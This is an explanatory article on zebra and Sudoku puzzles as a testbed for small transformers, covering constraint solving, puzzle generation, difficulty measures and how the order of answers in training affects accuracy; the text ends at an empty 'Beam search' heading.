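# Do small transformers trained on logic-grid puzzles learn to search and reason?

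## Logic-grid puzzles and the ways to solve them

In a logic-grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out which name, colour, drink or pet belongs to each house or person in a row. Exactly one arrangement fits all the clues, which are statements such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" or "the Spaniard owns the dog". The best-known version appeared in the magazine *Life International* on 17 December 1962. It gives fifteen numbered statements about five houses, from which the solver must work out who drinks water and who owns the zebra.

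Many people call the puzzle Einstein's riddle because legend says Albert Einstein wrote it as a boy. Others credit Lewis Carroll. No evidence supports either story, and the 1962 text names cigarette brands that did not exist in Carroll's lifetime or Einstein's boyhood. In *How to Solve the Zebra Problem*, van Dongen (2001) repeats the Carroll attribution as folklore and asks readers for a reference.

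Computer scientists have long used the zebra puzzle to teach and test programs that solve problems by logic, and UC Irvine (2026) still sets it as homework. AI researchers have recently used such puzzles to study whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, learns to reason when it is trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The puzzles are convenient for this because a program can generate any number of them, check answers exactly, and make them harder by adding houses or attributes. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a 42-million-parameter transformer that solves about 92% of its zebra puzzles. They note that ordinary constraint-solving software is far stronger, so the result is interesting for how the network gets its answers. Judging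 that requires knowing what it takes to solve a zebra puzzle.

### The puzzle as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a finite set of values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value and breaks no constraint. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) write zebra puzzles in this form in *ZebraLogic*, a benchmark of 1,000 such puzzles for language models. Each puzzle has N houses, numbered from left to right, and M attributes, such as name or drink. Each attribute *a* has a set V(a) of N values. The variable x(a, k) is the value of attribute *a* at house *k*, so the grid has N × M variables, one for each cell. Shah and colleagues use the word "entity" for whatever occupies a position in the row, whether a house or a person.

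In every puzzle, each value of an attribute appears exactly once, so x(a, 1), …, x(a, N) together make up the whole of V(a). These constraints alone allow (N!)^M grids, because each of the M attributes can be ordered along the row in N! ways, independently of the others. The clues must rule out all but one of these grids. There are 216 for three entities with three attributes, about 25 billion for the five-by-five puzzle in *Life International*, and about 1.4 × 10^17 for a six-by-six grid.

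Each clue is a further constraint. Shah and colleagues give a small example with three people in a row. Their names are Ali, Rose and Randy, their houses are gold, silver and indigo, and their drinks are orange juice, beer and coffee. If pos(v) stands for the position at which the value *v* sits, the five clues come out as follows:

1. The orange-juice drinker is immediately left of the coffee drinker: pos(coffee) = pos(juice) + 1.
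2. The beer drinker is somewhere to the left of the indigo house: pos(beer) < pos(indigo).
3. Rose is in position 1: pos(Rose) = 1.
4. Randy does not drink orange juice: pos(Randy) ≠ pos(juice).
5. Randy lives in the gold house: pos(Randy) = pos(gold).

These five clues cover four of the seven types in the Shah puzzles. The other three types place a value next to another on either side, at either end of the row, or somewhere between two other values.

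### Solving by elimination

Most people solve a puzzle like this by crossing out possibilities. A cell's candidate set contains the values still possible for it. At the start, each of the nine cells has three candidates, for a total of 27. Constraint propagation repeatedly removes the candidates that the clues rule out, without guessing, until it can remove no more.

Clue 3 is the obvious place to begin because it fills a cell. Clue 1 doesn't fill one, but it rules out coffee in position 1, which has nobody to its left, and juice in position 3. Clue 2 likewise rules out indigo in position 1 and beer in position 3. With juice and beer ruled out, position 3 must have coffee. The table shows the steps through to the solution. Each row shows the attribute that changes, after removing any settled value from the other positions.

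| Clue applied | Attribute | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Candidates left in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Name | Rose | Ali, Randy | Ali, Randy | 23 |
| 1 | Drink | juice, beer | juice, beer, coffee | beer, coffee | 21 |
| 2 | Colour | gold, silver | gold, silver, indigo | gold, silver, indigo | 20 |
| 2 | Drink | juice, beer | juice, beer | coffee | 18 |
| 1 again | Drink | beer | juice | coffee | 16 |
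| 5 | Colour | silver | gold, indigo | gold, indigo | 13 |
| 4 | Name | Rose | Ali | Randy | 11 |
| 5 again | Colour | silver | indigo | gold | 9 |

Each of the nine cells now has only one candidate left, so the puzzle is solved. Rose has the silver house and beer, Ali has the indigo house and orange juice, and Randy has the gold house and coffee.

The solver had to use clues 1 and 5 twice each. The first time, clue 5 showed only that gold is not in position 1, because Randy is not there either. It placed gold in position 3 only after clue 4 had placed Randy, which required the position of the juice, which in turn depended on the position of the coffee. So even in a single small puzzle, cells differ a lot in difficulty, and a cell's difficulty depends on when the solver reaches it. Working out the colour in position 3 takes a long chain of deductions at the start, but only one clue once the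 solver knows the names.

### When elimination stalls

This smaller puzzle is harder to solve. Three houses in a row hold a cat, a dog and a fox, one in each. The cat is next to the dog. The dog is next to the fox. The cat is not in house 3.

Suppose a solver takes the clues one at a time and treats "one animal per house" as a separate rule. The last clue removes the cat from house 3, but the solver can't eliminate anything else. The first clue still allows the cat in house 1 with the dog in house 2, or the cat in house 2 with the dog on either side. The second clue likewise eliminates no positions for the dog or the fox. The solver can't use the uniqueness rule because no house is settled yet. Houses 1 and 2 still have three candidates each, and house 3 has two.

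The solver can now guess. If the dog is in house 1, the cat and the fox must both be next to it, in house 2, which is impossible. The solver undoes that guess and tries the dog in house 3, but the cat and the fox must again both be in house 2. The dog must therefore be in house 2. Clue three keeps the cat out of house 3, so the cat is in house 1 and the order is cat, dog, fox. Guessing a value, following its consequences and undoing the guess if they lead to a contradiction is called backtracking search. Practical solvers combine it with propagation. They eliminate values until they can eliminate no more, then guess and go back to eliminating. Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly* combines the two in five pages of code that solve 40,000 hard Sudokus a second.

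The five-house zebra puzzle can follow the same pattern. Van Dongen works through a version with sports in place of cigarettes, checking one constraint at a time and keeping a list of possible house numbers for each of the 25 people, pets, drinks, colours and sports. Two clues fix the milk in house 3 and the Nigerian in house 1, and propagation puts the blue house second before it stalls. Checking what can still go in each house helps for a while. Yellow is the only colour left for house 1, which determines where the cricketer and the horse go, and Guinness is the only drink left for that house. After that, the method requires guessing. Van Dongen tries coffee in house 4, but both remaining places for the go player lead to contradictions, so he moves the coffee to house 5. Putting the poker player in house 2 also fails, but house 4 works, and everything else follows, with the zebra in the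 Japanese resident's house.

Whether a puzzle needs search depends on the rules the solver has. In the cat and dog puzzle, a solver that combines the first two clues needs no guess, because the dog has two different neighbours and only the middle house in a row of three has two neighbours. A solver that looks at one clue at a time can also avoid guessing if it applies the uniqueness rule along with each clue. If the cat and dog are side by side, they fill houses 1 and 2 or houses 2 and 3, so the fox is at one end. The dog is next to the fox, so it is in the middle.

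*Sudoku as a Constraint Problem* (Simonis, 2005) measured how many published Sudoku puzzles different propagation methods could solve without search. In Sudoku, each row, column and 3-by-3 block of a 9-by-9 grid must hold every digit once. Simonis called a puzzle *search-free* with respect to a propagation method if that method solves it alone. His weakest method, which fills a cell when only one digit is left for it, solved 5 of 66 puzzles that the *Daily Telegraph* graded "moderate". He then linked the cells to a second set of variables for the position of each digit, so that the program also placed a digit when only one position was left for it in a row, column or block. This method solved all 66. On a collection of 7,611 much sparser puzzles, each with 17 digits given, the first method solved none and the second solved 49%. Using the strongest reasoning about each row, column and block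 separately raised this to 70%, and adding rules for the cells where a row or column crosses a block raised it to 86%.

Constraint theory ranks such rules by strength. Arc consistency looks at pairs of variables and removes any value of one that is compatible with no value of the other. Path consistency looks at triples. *Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Helmert, 2025) shows the difference with a minimal example of three variables, each red or blue, no two of them equal. Every pair passes the test, since red can always go with blue, but checking the three together shows that the problem has no solution. Path consistency takes more computation, and its standard algorithm runs in time of order n³k⁵ for n variables with up to k values each. Even for ordinary Sudoku, it is not known how strong a rule must be to avoid guessing altogether. *Solving Sudoku with Consistency* (Howell, Woodward and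 colleagues, 2018) proposes a consistency rule that solves the hardest known 9-by-9 puzzles without search, but leaves open what the weakest sufficient rule would be.

The boundary also depends partly on what one counts as search. Simonis used a technique called shaving, which tries a value and deletes it from the candidates if it leads directly to a failure. This is the same step as the "guess" about the dog in house 1, but Simonis counts a puzzle solved this way as search-free. When he added shaving to his strongest row-and-block reasoning, every puzzle in his collections was search-free, including a set of 100 very hard ones, of which the same reasoning without shaving had solved 5.

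In the zebra experiments of Shah and colleagues, the solver behind the training data never guesses. It takes the clues one, two and three at a time, enters any value it can deduce, and starts over. The "search" in their title therefore means finding, among all the empty cells, one that the solver can fill next, rather than backtracking. They list this among the limitations of their work, since filling any cell one can is progress in these puzzles, whereas harder constraint problems may require backtracking. A network could learn everything this solver does without having to learn what to do after a wrong guess.

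### How hard the general problem is

Papers on zebra puzzles usually mention that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Zebra puzzles are in NP because a computer can quickly check a filled grid against the clues. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for solving zebra puzzles of every size would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

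Lin and colleagues derive the result from the NP-complete problem of completing a Latin square, where a partly filled N-by-N square must be filled in so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each row becomes an attribute and each column a house, so the row rule is the uniqueness constraint that zebra puzzles already have. The symbols already in the square become clues that put a value at a particular house, and the column rule becomes clues that two values are not at the same house. These two clue types are therefore enough to make the general problem NP-complete.

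The theorem describes how worst-case difficulty grows as N and M increase without limit, and it has no direct bearing on a grid of fixed size. Someone could solve the Ali, Rose and Randy puzzle by writing out all 216 arrangements. Nobody would do that with a six-by-six grid, but a good solver doesn't need to, and Lin and colleagues could run one 32 times on each of their puzzles to gauge the difficulty. The theorem also doesn't cover a restricted family of puzzles. Shah and colleagues kept only puzzles that their no-guess solver can finish, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of clues. As they note, the general problem is NP-hard, but the restricted problem they set their network is not, so the network's score is no evidence that a transformer has solved an NP-hard problem.

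NP-completeness also doesn't prove that large puzzles take exponential time, though people often use it that way. Lin and colleagues infer from it that the amount of reasoning a language model has to write out may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The exponential claim usually rested on a separate assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c above zero. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a new algorithm, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis therefore no longer supports claims that such problems need exponential time, though P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm changes nothing for puzzles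 that people actually set. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### What a transformer does with a puzzle

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For a general language model, a token is a word or part of a word. Shah and colleagues leave out the puzzle's wording and encode each clue as a type of relation followed by the attributes and entities that stand in it. Each cell of the answer takes three tokens, for the entity, the attribute and the value, such as "position 3, colour, gold". The answer is therefore 27 tokens long for a three-by-three puzzle and 108 for a six-by-six puzzle.

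The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (eight in the Shah model). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small sub-network then transforms the result at each position. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

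Researchers train the network on puzzles followed by their answers. At each position in the answer, the network assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if p is 90% and about 2.3 if p is 10%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this millions of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to candidate sets or contradictions. If the trained network represents something like a candidate set, it does so because that helped it predict the next token.

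To answer a new puzzle, the network runs a forward pass, picks a likely next token (in the simplest scheme, the most likely one), adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats. Models that generate output this way are called autoregressive. Each forward pass uses the same number of layers, so a token that follows from a single clue gets the same depth of computation as one that depends on a long chain of deductions.

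That is why writing out intermediate steps can help. If the network has to produce the colour in position 3 first, it must fit the whole chain from the coffee to the juice to Randy to the gold house into one forward pass. If the drinks and names are already in the sequence, the network can read off that Randy is in position 3 and needs only clue 5. Each value it writes becomes an input for later passes. Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same effect in general language models by getting the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The Shah format has no commentary between the cells, so the filled cells are the only intermediate steps, and the order in which the network fills them matters.

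Backtracking is harder to do this way. A conventional solver erases a wrong guess, but an autoregressive transformer cannot erase a token, so a wrong value stays in the input for every later pass. The transformer would have to either test the alternatives inside a single forward pass, within its fixed number of layers, or write down the guess, write down that it failed, and continue with the failed attempt still in the input.

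## Generating puzzles and controlling their difficulty

The program that generates the puzzles determines whether a network ever has to recover from a wrong guess. Each puzzle's clues must fit exactly one grid, and people who write puzzles by hand sometimes get this wrong. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) collected 77 published puzzles and had to discard eight. One had a clue about a label that was missing from its category, and others had several solutions. Six more had a unique solution only if the solver treated the opening story as an extra clue.

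A generator avoids this by testing each set of clues before accepting it. Shah and colleagues test whether a particular solver can finish the puzzle, while Lin and colleagues test whether the solution is unique. The two tests produce different puzzles.

### Adding clues until a solver finishes

The Shah generator works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of clues.
2. Add a random clue that is not already in the set.
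3. Run the solver. It tries single clues, then pairs, then triples. Whenever these determine the value of a cell, it fills in the cell and goes through the clues again.
4. If the solver gets stuck before the grid is full, return to step 2.
5. Once the solver finishes, delete the clues it did not use.

A program can ensure that the random clues don't contradict each other by drawing them all from one hidden grid. The solver needs little compute. With ten clues, it has 175 singles, pairs and triples to check, and with twenty it has 1,350.

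In every puzzle that passes this test, at least one empty cell at each stage follows from the cells already filled and at most three clues.

The test also rejects some puzzles that people would find easy. Suppose there are five houses, and four clues each rule out one of houses 1 to 4 for the cat. A person would cross out those four and put the cat in house 5. The solver that Shah and colleagues describe records filled cells, not crossed-out candidates, so it would need all four clues at once and can use only three. The generator would keep adding clues until the solver had another way to place the cat, and would then delete any of the four that the solver had not used. The solver's limits therefore affect which clues the puzzles contain, as well as keeping out guesswork.

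Step 5 doesn't guarantee that every remaining clue is necessary, because the solver may have used a clue early to fill a cell that the other clues would have filled later.

### Removing clues while the solution stays unique

The ZebraLogic generator starts with the answer:

1. Choose the number of houses and attributes. Draw the attributes from a list of 25, always including the name.
2. Fill the grid at random.
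3. List every clue of the permitted types that is true of this grid.
4. Pick a clue at random and remove it. If the grid is still the only solution, leave the clue out. Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop when no clue can be removed.

Step 4 relies on a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions, or proves that none exist. Each variable stands for a statement such as "the cat is in house 2". To check that a puzzle has only one solution, a program can add a condition that rules out the known grid and run the solver again. If no solution remains, the known grid is the only one.

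Reimplementations should follow Lin and colleagues' prose description rather than their printed pseudocode. The pseudocode has a stray "break" that ends the loop after the first successful removal, which would leave almost every clue in place. With their clue types, a three-by-three grid has just over 100 true clues and a six-by-six grid has about 1,450, but the finished puzzles average 10.4 clues.

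The result is locally minimal, meaning that removing any one clue would allow a second solution. The puzzle about Ali, Rose and Randy has this property. Without the clue that Randy does not drink orange juice, for example, he could be in position 2 or 3. Removing clues in a different order could leave a smaller set. Lin and colleagues choose which clues to remove at random, but give simple types, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3", a higher chance of removal. This tilts the finished puzzles towards indirect clues.

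The uniqueness test only counts solutions, so it passes some puzzles that a solver cannot finish without guessing. Lin and colleagues report that many of their puzzles require assumptions that the solver must later revise, although the number of such puzzles depends on the solver's rules.

The difference comes from the test, not from whether the program adds or removes clues. The generator in *The Bicameral Model* (2026) also starts with no clues and adds them one at a time, but it stops when the solution is unique and then removes any clue not needed to keep it unique. This procedure doesn't exclude puzzles that need a guess. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, use a similar method and keep a new clue only if it changes the number of solutions, which they note favours informative clues. Their program samples all clue types equally often by default, but clues that place two values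 in different houses are rare in the finished puzzles because each rules out few possibilities.

A uniqueness check on formal clues also misses mistakes that arise when the program turns them into English. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reused ZebraLogic and had to exclude invalid puzzles in which two categories shared a value. If "cat" can be both a pet and a favourite animal, a clue about the cat is ambiguous. Bruun and Smart found a similar problem in about 11% of their puzzles with four houses and five attributes, where an irrelevant clue about watching football appeared alongside the hobby of playing football. Shah and colleagues avoid such problems by using coded clues.

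### What the clues say

The two generators share most of their clue types. The last column of the table gives the fraction of all grids that fit a single clue when there are six positions and the values come from different attributes. For example, 5 of the 36 possible pairs of positions fit "immediately left of".

| Clue | Shah puzzles | ZebraLogic | Grids that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is at a given position | yes | yes | 17% |
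| Two values are together | yes | yes | 17% |
| Value is not at a given position | yes | yes | 83% |
| Two values are not together | yes | see below | 83% |
| Immediately left of | yes | yes | 14% |
| Next to, on either side | yes | yes | 28% |
| Somewhere left of | yes | yes | 42% |
| At either end of the row | yes | no | 33% |
| Somewhere between two others | yes | no | 19% |
| Exactly one house between | no | yes | 22% |
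| Exactly two houses between | no | yes | 17% |

Shah and colleagues count seven types of clue because they group "is" clues about positions with "is" clues about pairs of values, and do the same for "is not" clues. ZebraLogic also has "right of" versions of its "left of" clues.

The meaning of ZebraLogic's NotAt clue type is unclear. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with "the musician does not drink tea", which puts two values in different houses, but the NotAt clues in their worked example exclude a value from a particular house. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer et al., 2026), which translates the benchmark's clues for a symbolic solver, lists only the version that excludes a value from a house. The difference matters because the NP-completeness proof uses clues that put two values in different houses. If every clue either places a value at a house or excludes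 it from one, each attribute is a separate matching problem that a computer can solve quickly.

A clue that excludes many grids doesn't necessarily make a puzzle easier. For example, "the tea drinker is immediately left of the cat owner" excludes 86% of grids, but the solver can't use it to fill a cell until they know where one of the two lives. Using 100 puzzles of each size, Bruun and Smart found no consistent link between the mix of clue types and the cell accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

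### Measuring difficulty by size

The simplest measure of difficulty is grid size. In *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), for instance, low difficulty means two or three houses and attributes, medium means three or four, and high means four or five. These groups overlap, so a three-by-three puzzle can count as low or medium. Puzzles in the high group have between about 330,000 and 25 billion possible grids.

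Counting cells doesn't help much, because houses and attributes contribute differently to the (N!)^M possible grids. Four different shapes have 12 cells:

| Houses × attributes | Calculation | Possible grids |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 2^6 | 64 |
| 3 × 4 | 6^4 | 1,296 |
| 4 × 3 | 24^3 | 13,824 |
| 6 × 2 | 720^2 | 518,400 |

Lin and colleagues therefore group puzzles by the number of possible grids, which they call the size of the search space. Small puzzles have fewer than 1,000 possible grids, medium ones up to a million, large ones up to 10 billion, and extra-large ones more. A three-by-three puzzle is small, and a six-by-six puzzle is extra-large.

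The formula's main fault is that it leaves out the clues. Suppose that in a six-by-six puzzle, five clues say where five of the people live. For each of the other five attributes, five more clues match a value to a named person ("Rose drinks tea"). These 30 clues determine the whole grid. The first five each fill a cell immediately. The sixth person must then live in the remaining house, and each of the other 25 clues also fills a cell immediately. The puzzle is also locally minimal, since removing any clue lets two values swap places. A solver never has to choose between alternatives, even though there are 1.4 × 10^17 possible grids. The puzzle about the cat, the dog and the fox has only six possible grids, but a solver that takes one clue at a time cannot solve it.

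When clues propagate well, the work grows with the number of cells to fill and clues to check, and much more slowly than the number of possible grids. People's solving times show a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues give rough times of about 15 seconds for a two-by-two puzzle, 90 seconds for three-by-three, and 10 to 15 minutes for four-by-four. From three-by-three to four-by-four, the time grows up to tenfold, while the number of possible grids grows 1,536-fold. Programs can handle much larger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues used the ZebraLogic method to make a harder set, ZebraExtreme, with up to 10^46 possible grids per puzzle.

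### Measuring difficulty by a solver's mistakes

The number of contradictions a solver meets is a measure of difficulty that does take account of the clues. Z3, a general-purpose backtracking solver, records a new condition after each contradiction, or conflict, so that it won't repeat the mistake. The number of conflicts varies with the order of the guesses. In the cat and dog puzzle, a solver meets no conflicts if it first tries the dog in house 2, but at least one if it starts with house 1. Lin and colleagues therefore average the number over their 32 runs on each puzzle.

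*Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. It introduces ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 puzzles built to have more conflicts in each of ZebraLogic's size groups.

| Size group | Typical number of grids, ZebraLogic | Typical number of grids, ZebraLogic-Hard | Conflicts, ZebraLogic | Conflicts, ZebraLogic-Hard |
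|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^1.3 | 10^2.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 10^3.6 | 10^4.4 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Large | 10^6.8 | 10^7.5 | 27.1 | 50.2 |
| Extra-large | 10^12.4 | 10^12.6 | 83.6 | 161.4 |

The extra-large group gives the cleanest comparison. ZebraLogic-Hard has nearly twice as many conflicts there, but its typical search space is less than twice as large, a small difference in a group that spans seven orders of magnitude. In the small group, the search space is also about 13 times as large for the harder puzzles, which may explain part of the increase in conflicts.

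Conflicts are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because they depend on Z3's particular rules and on how the clues are translated into logic. A solver with stronger rules may not need to guess at all. Shah and colleagues, for example, kept only Sudokus that their own solver could finish with seven strategies and no guessing. Yet some of these puzzles had difficulty ratings above 3, based on how much a different solver had to guess once its simple rules stopped making progress.

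A puzzle with no conflicts can still be hard. Lin and colleagues say that such puzzles usually need only forward deduction, but the chain of deductions may be long. Z3 can follow twenty forced steps without a conflict, but a transformer that has to produce the last value first must fit all twenty into one forward pass. The number of dependent steps behind each cell would therefore be a useful third measure of difficulty for small transformers. The Shah solver already provides part of this information, because it records the order in which it fills the cells and can record how many clues it combined for each one.

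### New puzzles and new kinds of puzzle

Shah and colleagues generated 20,000 puzzles for each of the 16 sizes from three-by-three to six-by-six, and set aside 15,000 of the 320,000 at random for testing. They argue that there are so many possible puzzles that the training and test sets almost certainly don't overlap. This argument is convincing for large grids but less so for the smallest, where it would be better to check for overlap. Jeon and colleagues compared the clues and solution of every test puzzle with those in training and found no exact repeats, though this check would miss a test puzzle that differs from a training puzzle only in its names.

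Even if no puzzle is repeated, different puzzles can have the same answer. A three-by-three puzzle in coded form has only 216 possible grids, and the Shah training set has about 19,000 puzzles of this size. If the generator uses all grids equally often, each answer appears in training nearly 90 times. The network still has to work out from the clues which of the 216 is right, but only the clues are new in a "new" puzzle of this size. A new six-by-six puzzle almost always has an answer that didn't appear in training as well.

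Random splitting also gives the test puzzles the same sizes and mix of clues as the training puzzles, and both sets have passed the same acceptance test. In the Shah puzzles, there is always another cell that follows from at most three clues, and a network can come to rely on this and be unable to solve puzzles where it isn't true. In a locally minimal puzzle, every clue adds information that the others don't provide, so the fact that a clue is present also gives a little information about the rest. A high score on new puzzles from the same generator shows that the network has learned more than a list of answers, but not that it could solve puzzles made differently.

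*The Bicameral Model* tests these two questions separately. One test uses 1,000 new puzzles from the training generator, which the paper calls in-distribution. The other uses ZebraLogic to measure transfer to a different distribution. On ZebraLogic, a network trained on Shah puzzles would face smaller grids, unfamiliar clue types and puzzles that may need backtracking, all at once, so a lower score would be hard to interpret. To isolate backtracking, an experimenter could keep the Shah sizes and clue types and replace only the solver test with a uniqueness test.

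Other researchers can make comparisons like this only if the experimenter reports how the puzzles came about:

- the grid sizes and the number of puzzles of each size, since an overall score is an average over them;
- the clue types, and how often each appears in the finished puzzles as well as how often the program samples it;
- the acceptance test, including the solver's rules and any time limit, because a time limit can remove the hardest puzzles;
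- the method of removing spare clues, the average number left, and whether the program adds irrelevant ones;
- the order of the clues, which can reveal how the generator chose them unless the program shuffles them;
- the difficulty measure, with the solver, the encoding and the number of runs if it counts conflicts;
- the check for overlap between training and test puzzles, and whether it catches renamed copies.

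## Training a small transformer on solved puzzles

Every generated puzzle comes with its solution. The solver that Shah and colleagues used for their zebra puzzles also records the order in which it fills the cells, and they wrote the training answers in that order. Their network solves 91% of its test puzzles after training on answers in solver order, but almost none after training on the same answers in random order.

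### Puzzles and answers as tokens

The network reads coded clues instead of English ones. In an example from the notes to the released code, *llm-reasoning-logic-puzzles* by kulinshah98, the clue begins with a token for "immediately left". A marker for the left-hand side and "n 0 2" (house number 2) follow, then a marker for the right-hand side and "c 1 2" (the first attribute has the value 2), and a last marker ends the clue. If value 2 of the first attribute were tea, the English version would be "house 2 is immediately left of the tea drinker".

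*Insertion Language Models* (Patel, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), which reused the puzzles, lists a vocabulary of 16 symbols: the digits 0 to 5, seven relations and three markers. The same digit can stand for a position, an attribute or a value, and the network has to learn which from the surrounding tokens. Because the clues are coded, the results don't show whether such a network could solve the puzzles as worded in a magazine.

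The answer comes after the clues and is written as entity-attribute-value triplets. In Sudoku, each triplet holds a row, a column and a digit. The triplets for the printed digits come first, then those for the missing ones, making 243 tokens in total. Shah and colleagues apply the loss only to the answer. Training the network to predict the printed digits would be of little use, because it can't deduce which ones the puzzle-setter chose to print.

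The answers leave out most of what the solver does. Of the Sudoku solver's seven strategies, two fill a cell and five only remove candidates. In a "naked pair", for example, two cells in the same row can hold only the same two digits, so the solver removes those digits from the rest of the row. The released data records which strategies led to each digit, but the network trains only on the row, column and digit. If the next cell in the list depends on four eliminations, the training text omits them, and the network must do the equivalent work inside the few forward passes that produce the triplet. Shah and colleagues found that the network needs a helpful order of cells, but not a full record of the solver's search.

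### The network and the training run

Shah and colleagues trained one network on zebra puzzles and another on Sudoku. Both follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each has eight layers, with eight attention heads per layer. The heads in a layer run in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens. The network represents each token as a list of 576 numbers. After each attention step, a sub-network expands this list to 3,456 numbers and shrinks it back to 576. Each layer has about 1.3 million parameters for attention and about 4 million for the sub-network, which comes to 42 million over the eight layers.

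Shah and colleagues trained on 305,000 zebra puzzles and set aside another 15,000 for testing. For Sudoku, they kept the 1.9 million puzzles from a public collection that their solver could finish, then trained on 1.8 million of these and tested on the rest. Each training step used a batch of 64 puzzles, and a run lasted 4 million steps. The learning rate, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted, rose to 0.0001 in a short warm-up and then fell gradually to a fifth of that.

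With these settings, the network trains on four million batches of 64, or 256 million puzzles, which is about 840 passes through the zebra training set or 140 through the Sudoku set. Shah and colleagues don't state the number of passes, and 840 may be too high. kulinshah98 notes that the released zebra data has about 1.5 million training puzzles, which a run of the same length would go through about 170 times. Patel and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, which they describe as following the original set-up. If the original run was also that short, all these estimates fall by a factor of eight.

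A network that sees the same puzzles hundreds of times can memorise them. A filled zebra grid takes about 26 bits to specify, on average over the 16 sizes, so the 305,000 training grids take about 8 million bits. The network has 42 million parameters and may well have room for all of them. Accuracy on the training puzzles would therefore be poor evidence of reasoning, and Shah and colleagues report scores on held-out puzzles.

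A memorised grid helps little on a new puzzle, except at three-by-three, where the same 216 grids recur. But heavy repetition could also lead the network to learn accidental regularities in those 305,000 puzzles instead of rules that hold for all puzzles. An experimenter could avoid this by never showing the same puzzle twice. The generator can make as many puzzles as needed, although a run of this length would use 256 million.

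### The same answer in different orders

A filled grid has no natural reading order, so Shah and colleagues compared three. The fixed order goes row by row from the top left for Sudoku. For zebra puzzles, it lists the first attribute of every house from left to right, then the second attribute, and so on. Random order shuffles the cells. Solver order lists them as the solver filled them, so it differs from puzzle to puzzle.

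The puzzle about Ali, Rose and Randy shows why this might matter. A solver of the kind Shah and colleagues describe would first use clue 3 to put Rose in position 1. It would then work out the drinks from clues 1 and 2 together, the other two names from clue 4, and the colours from clues 5 and 2, never needing more than two clues at a time.

Suppose instead that the answer has a fixed order beginning with the names. Right after Rose, the network must write who is in position 2. The correct name is Ali, because Randy doesn't drink orange juice and the juice is in position 2. But the network has not written any drinks yet, so it has to combine clues 1, 2 and 4 to locate the juice and rule out Randy before it writes the name. The rest of this puzzle is easy once the names are right.

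The order also affects what the network can learn from each token. In solver order, the entity and attribute tokens train the network to pick a cell that it can fill now, and the value token trains it to fill that cell. In fixed order, the next cell is always known, so the network learns about the puzzle only from the value tokens. In random order, the next cell is unpredictable. With 36 cells empty, the best the network can do is give each one a probability of 1/36, for a loss of about 3.6 on the entity and attribute tokens together. Random order also requires the network to fill any cell at any stage, however many deductions that takes.

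During testing, an answer counts as correct if every value is right, regardless of order. The table gives the results when the network picks the most probable token at each step.

| Task | Order in training | Cell accuracy | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Solver | 95.63% | 91.17% |
| Zebra | Fixed | shown only as a curve | 79.36% |
| Zebra | Random | shown only as a curve | almost 0% |
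| Sudoku | Solver | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Sudoku | Fixed | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Sudoku | Random | about 52% | about 1% |

Shah and colleagues plotted zebra results from 1,000 evaluation puzzles. At that sample size, which puzzles happened to be chosen could move a score by about two percentage points in either direction, too little to explain the 12-point gap between solver order and fixed order. But they give only one figure for each order, and a second training run might give a somewhat different one.

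The solver-order Sudoku network solves almost all of the easiest puzzles and fewer as the difficulty rating rises. It still solves about half of those rated between 3 and 3.5, where a solver with only simple rules has to guess several times.

The gap between cell accuracy and puzzle accuracy is surprisingly small. These Sudokus have at least 50 empty cells, so a network that filled each cell correctly 94.23% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 5% of the puzzles. This network solves 87.18%, so most of its mistakes must be in a small number of puzzles. Dividing the share of wrong cells by the share of failed puzzles shows that the network gets nearly half of the empty cells wrong, on average, in the Sudokus it fails. The figure for zebra puzzles is about the same.

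Mistakes cluster because the network can't erase a wrong value. The cells already in the sequence come from the solver during training and are always right, but during testing they come from the network, so after one wrong value it is working from a grid unlike any it has trained on. In Sudoku, Shah and colleagues found that the first mistake tends to come early, while most cells are still empty, but that mistakes overall tend to come later. They attribute the later ones to the wrong values already in the input.

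### Beam search

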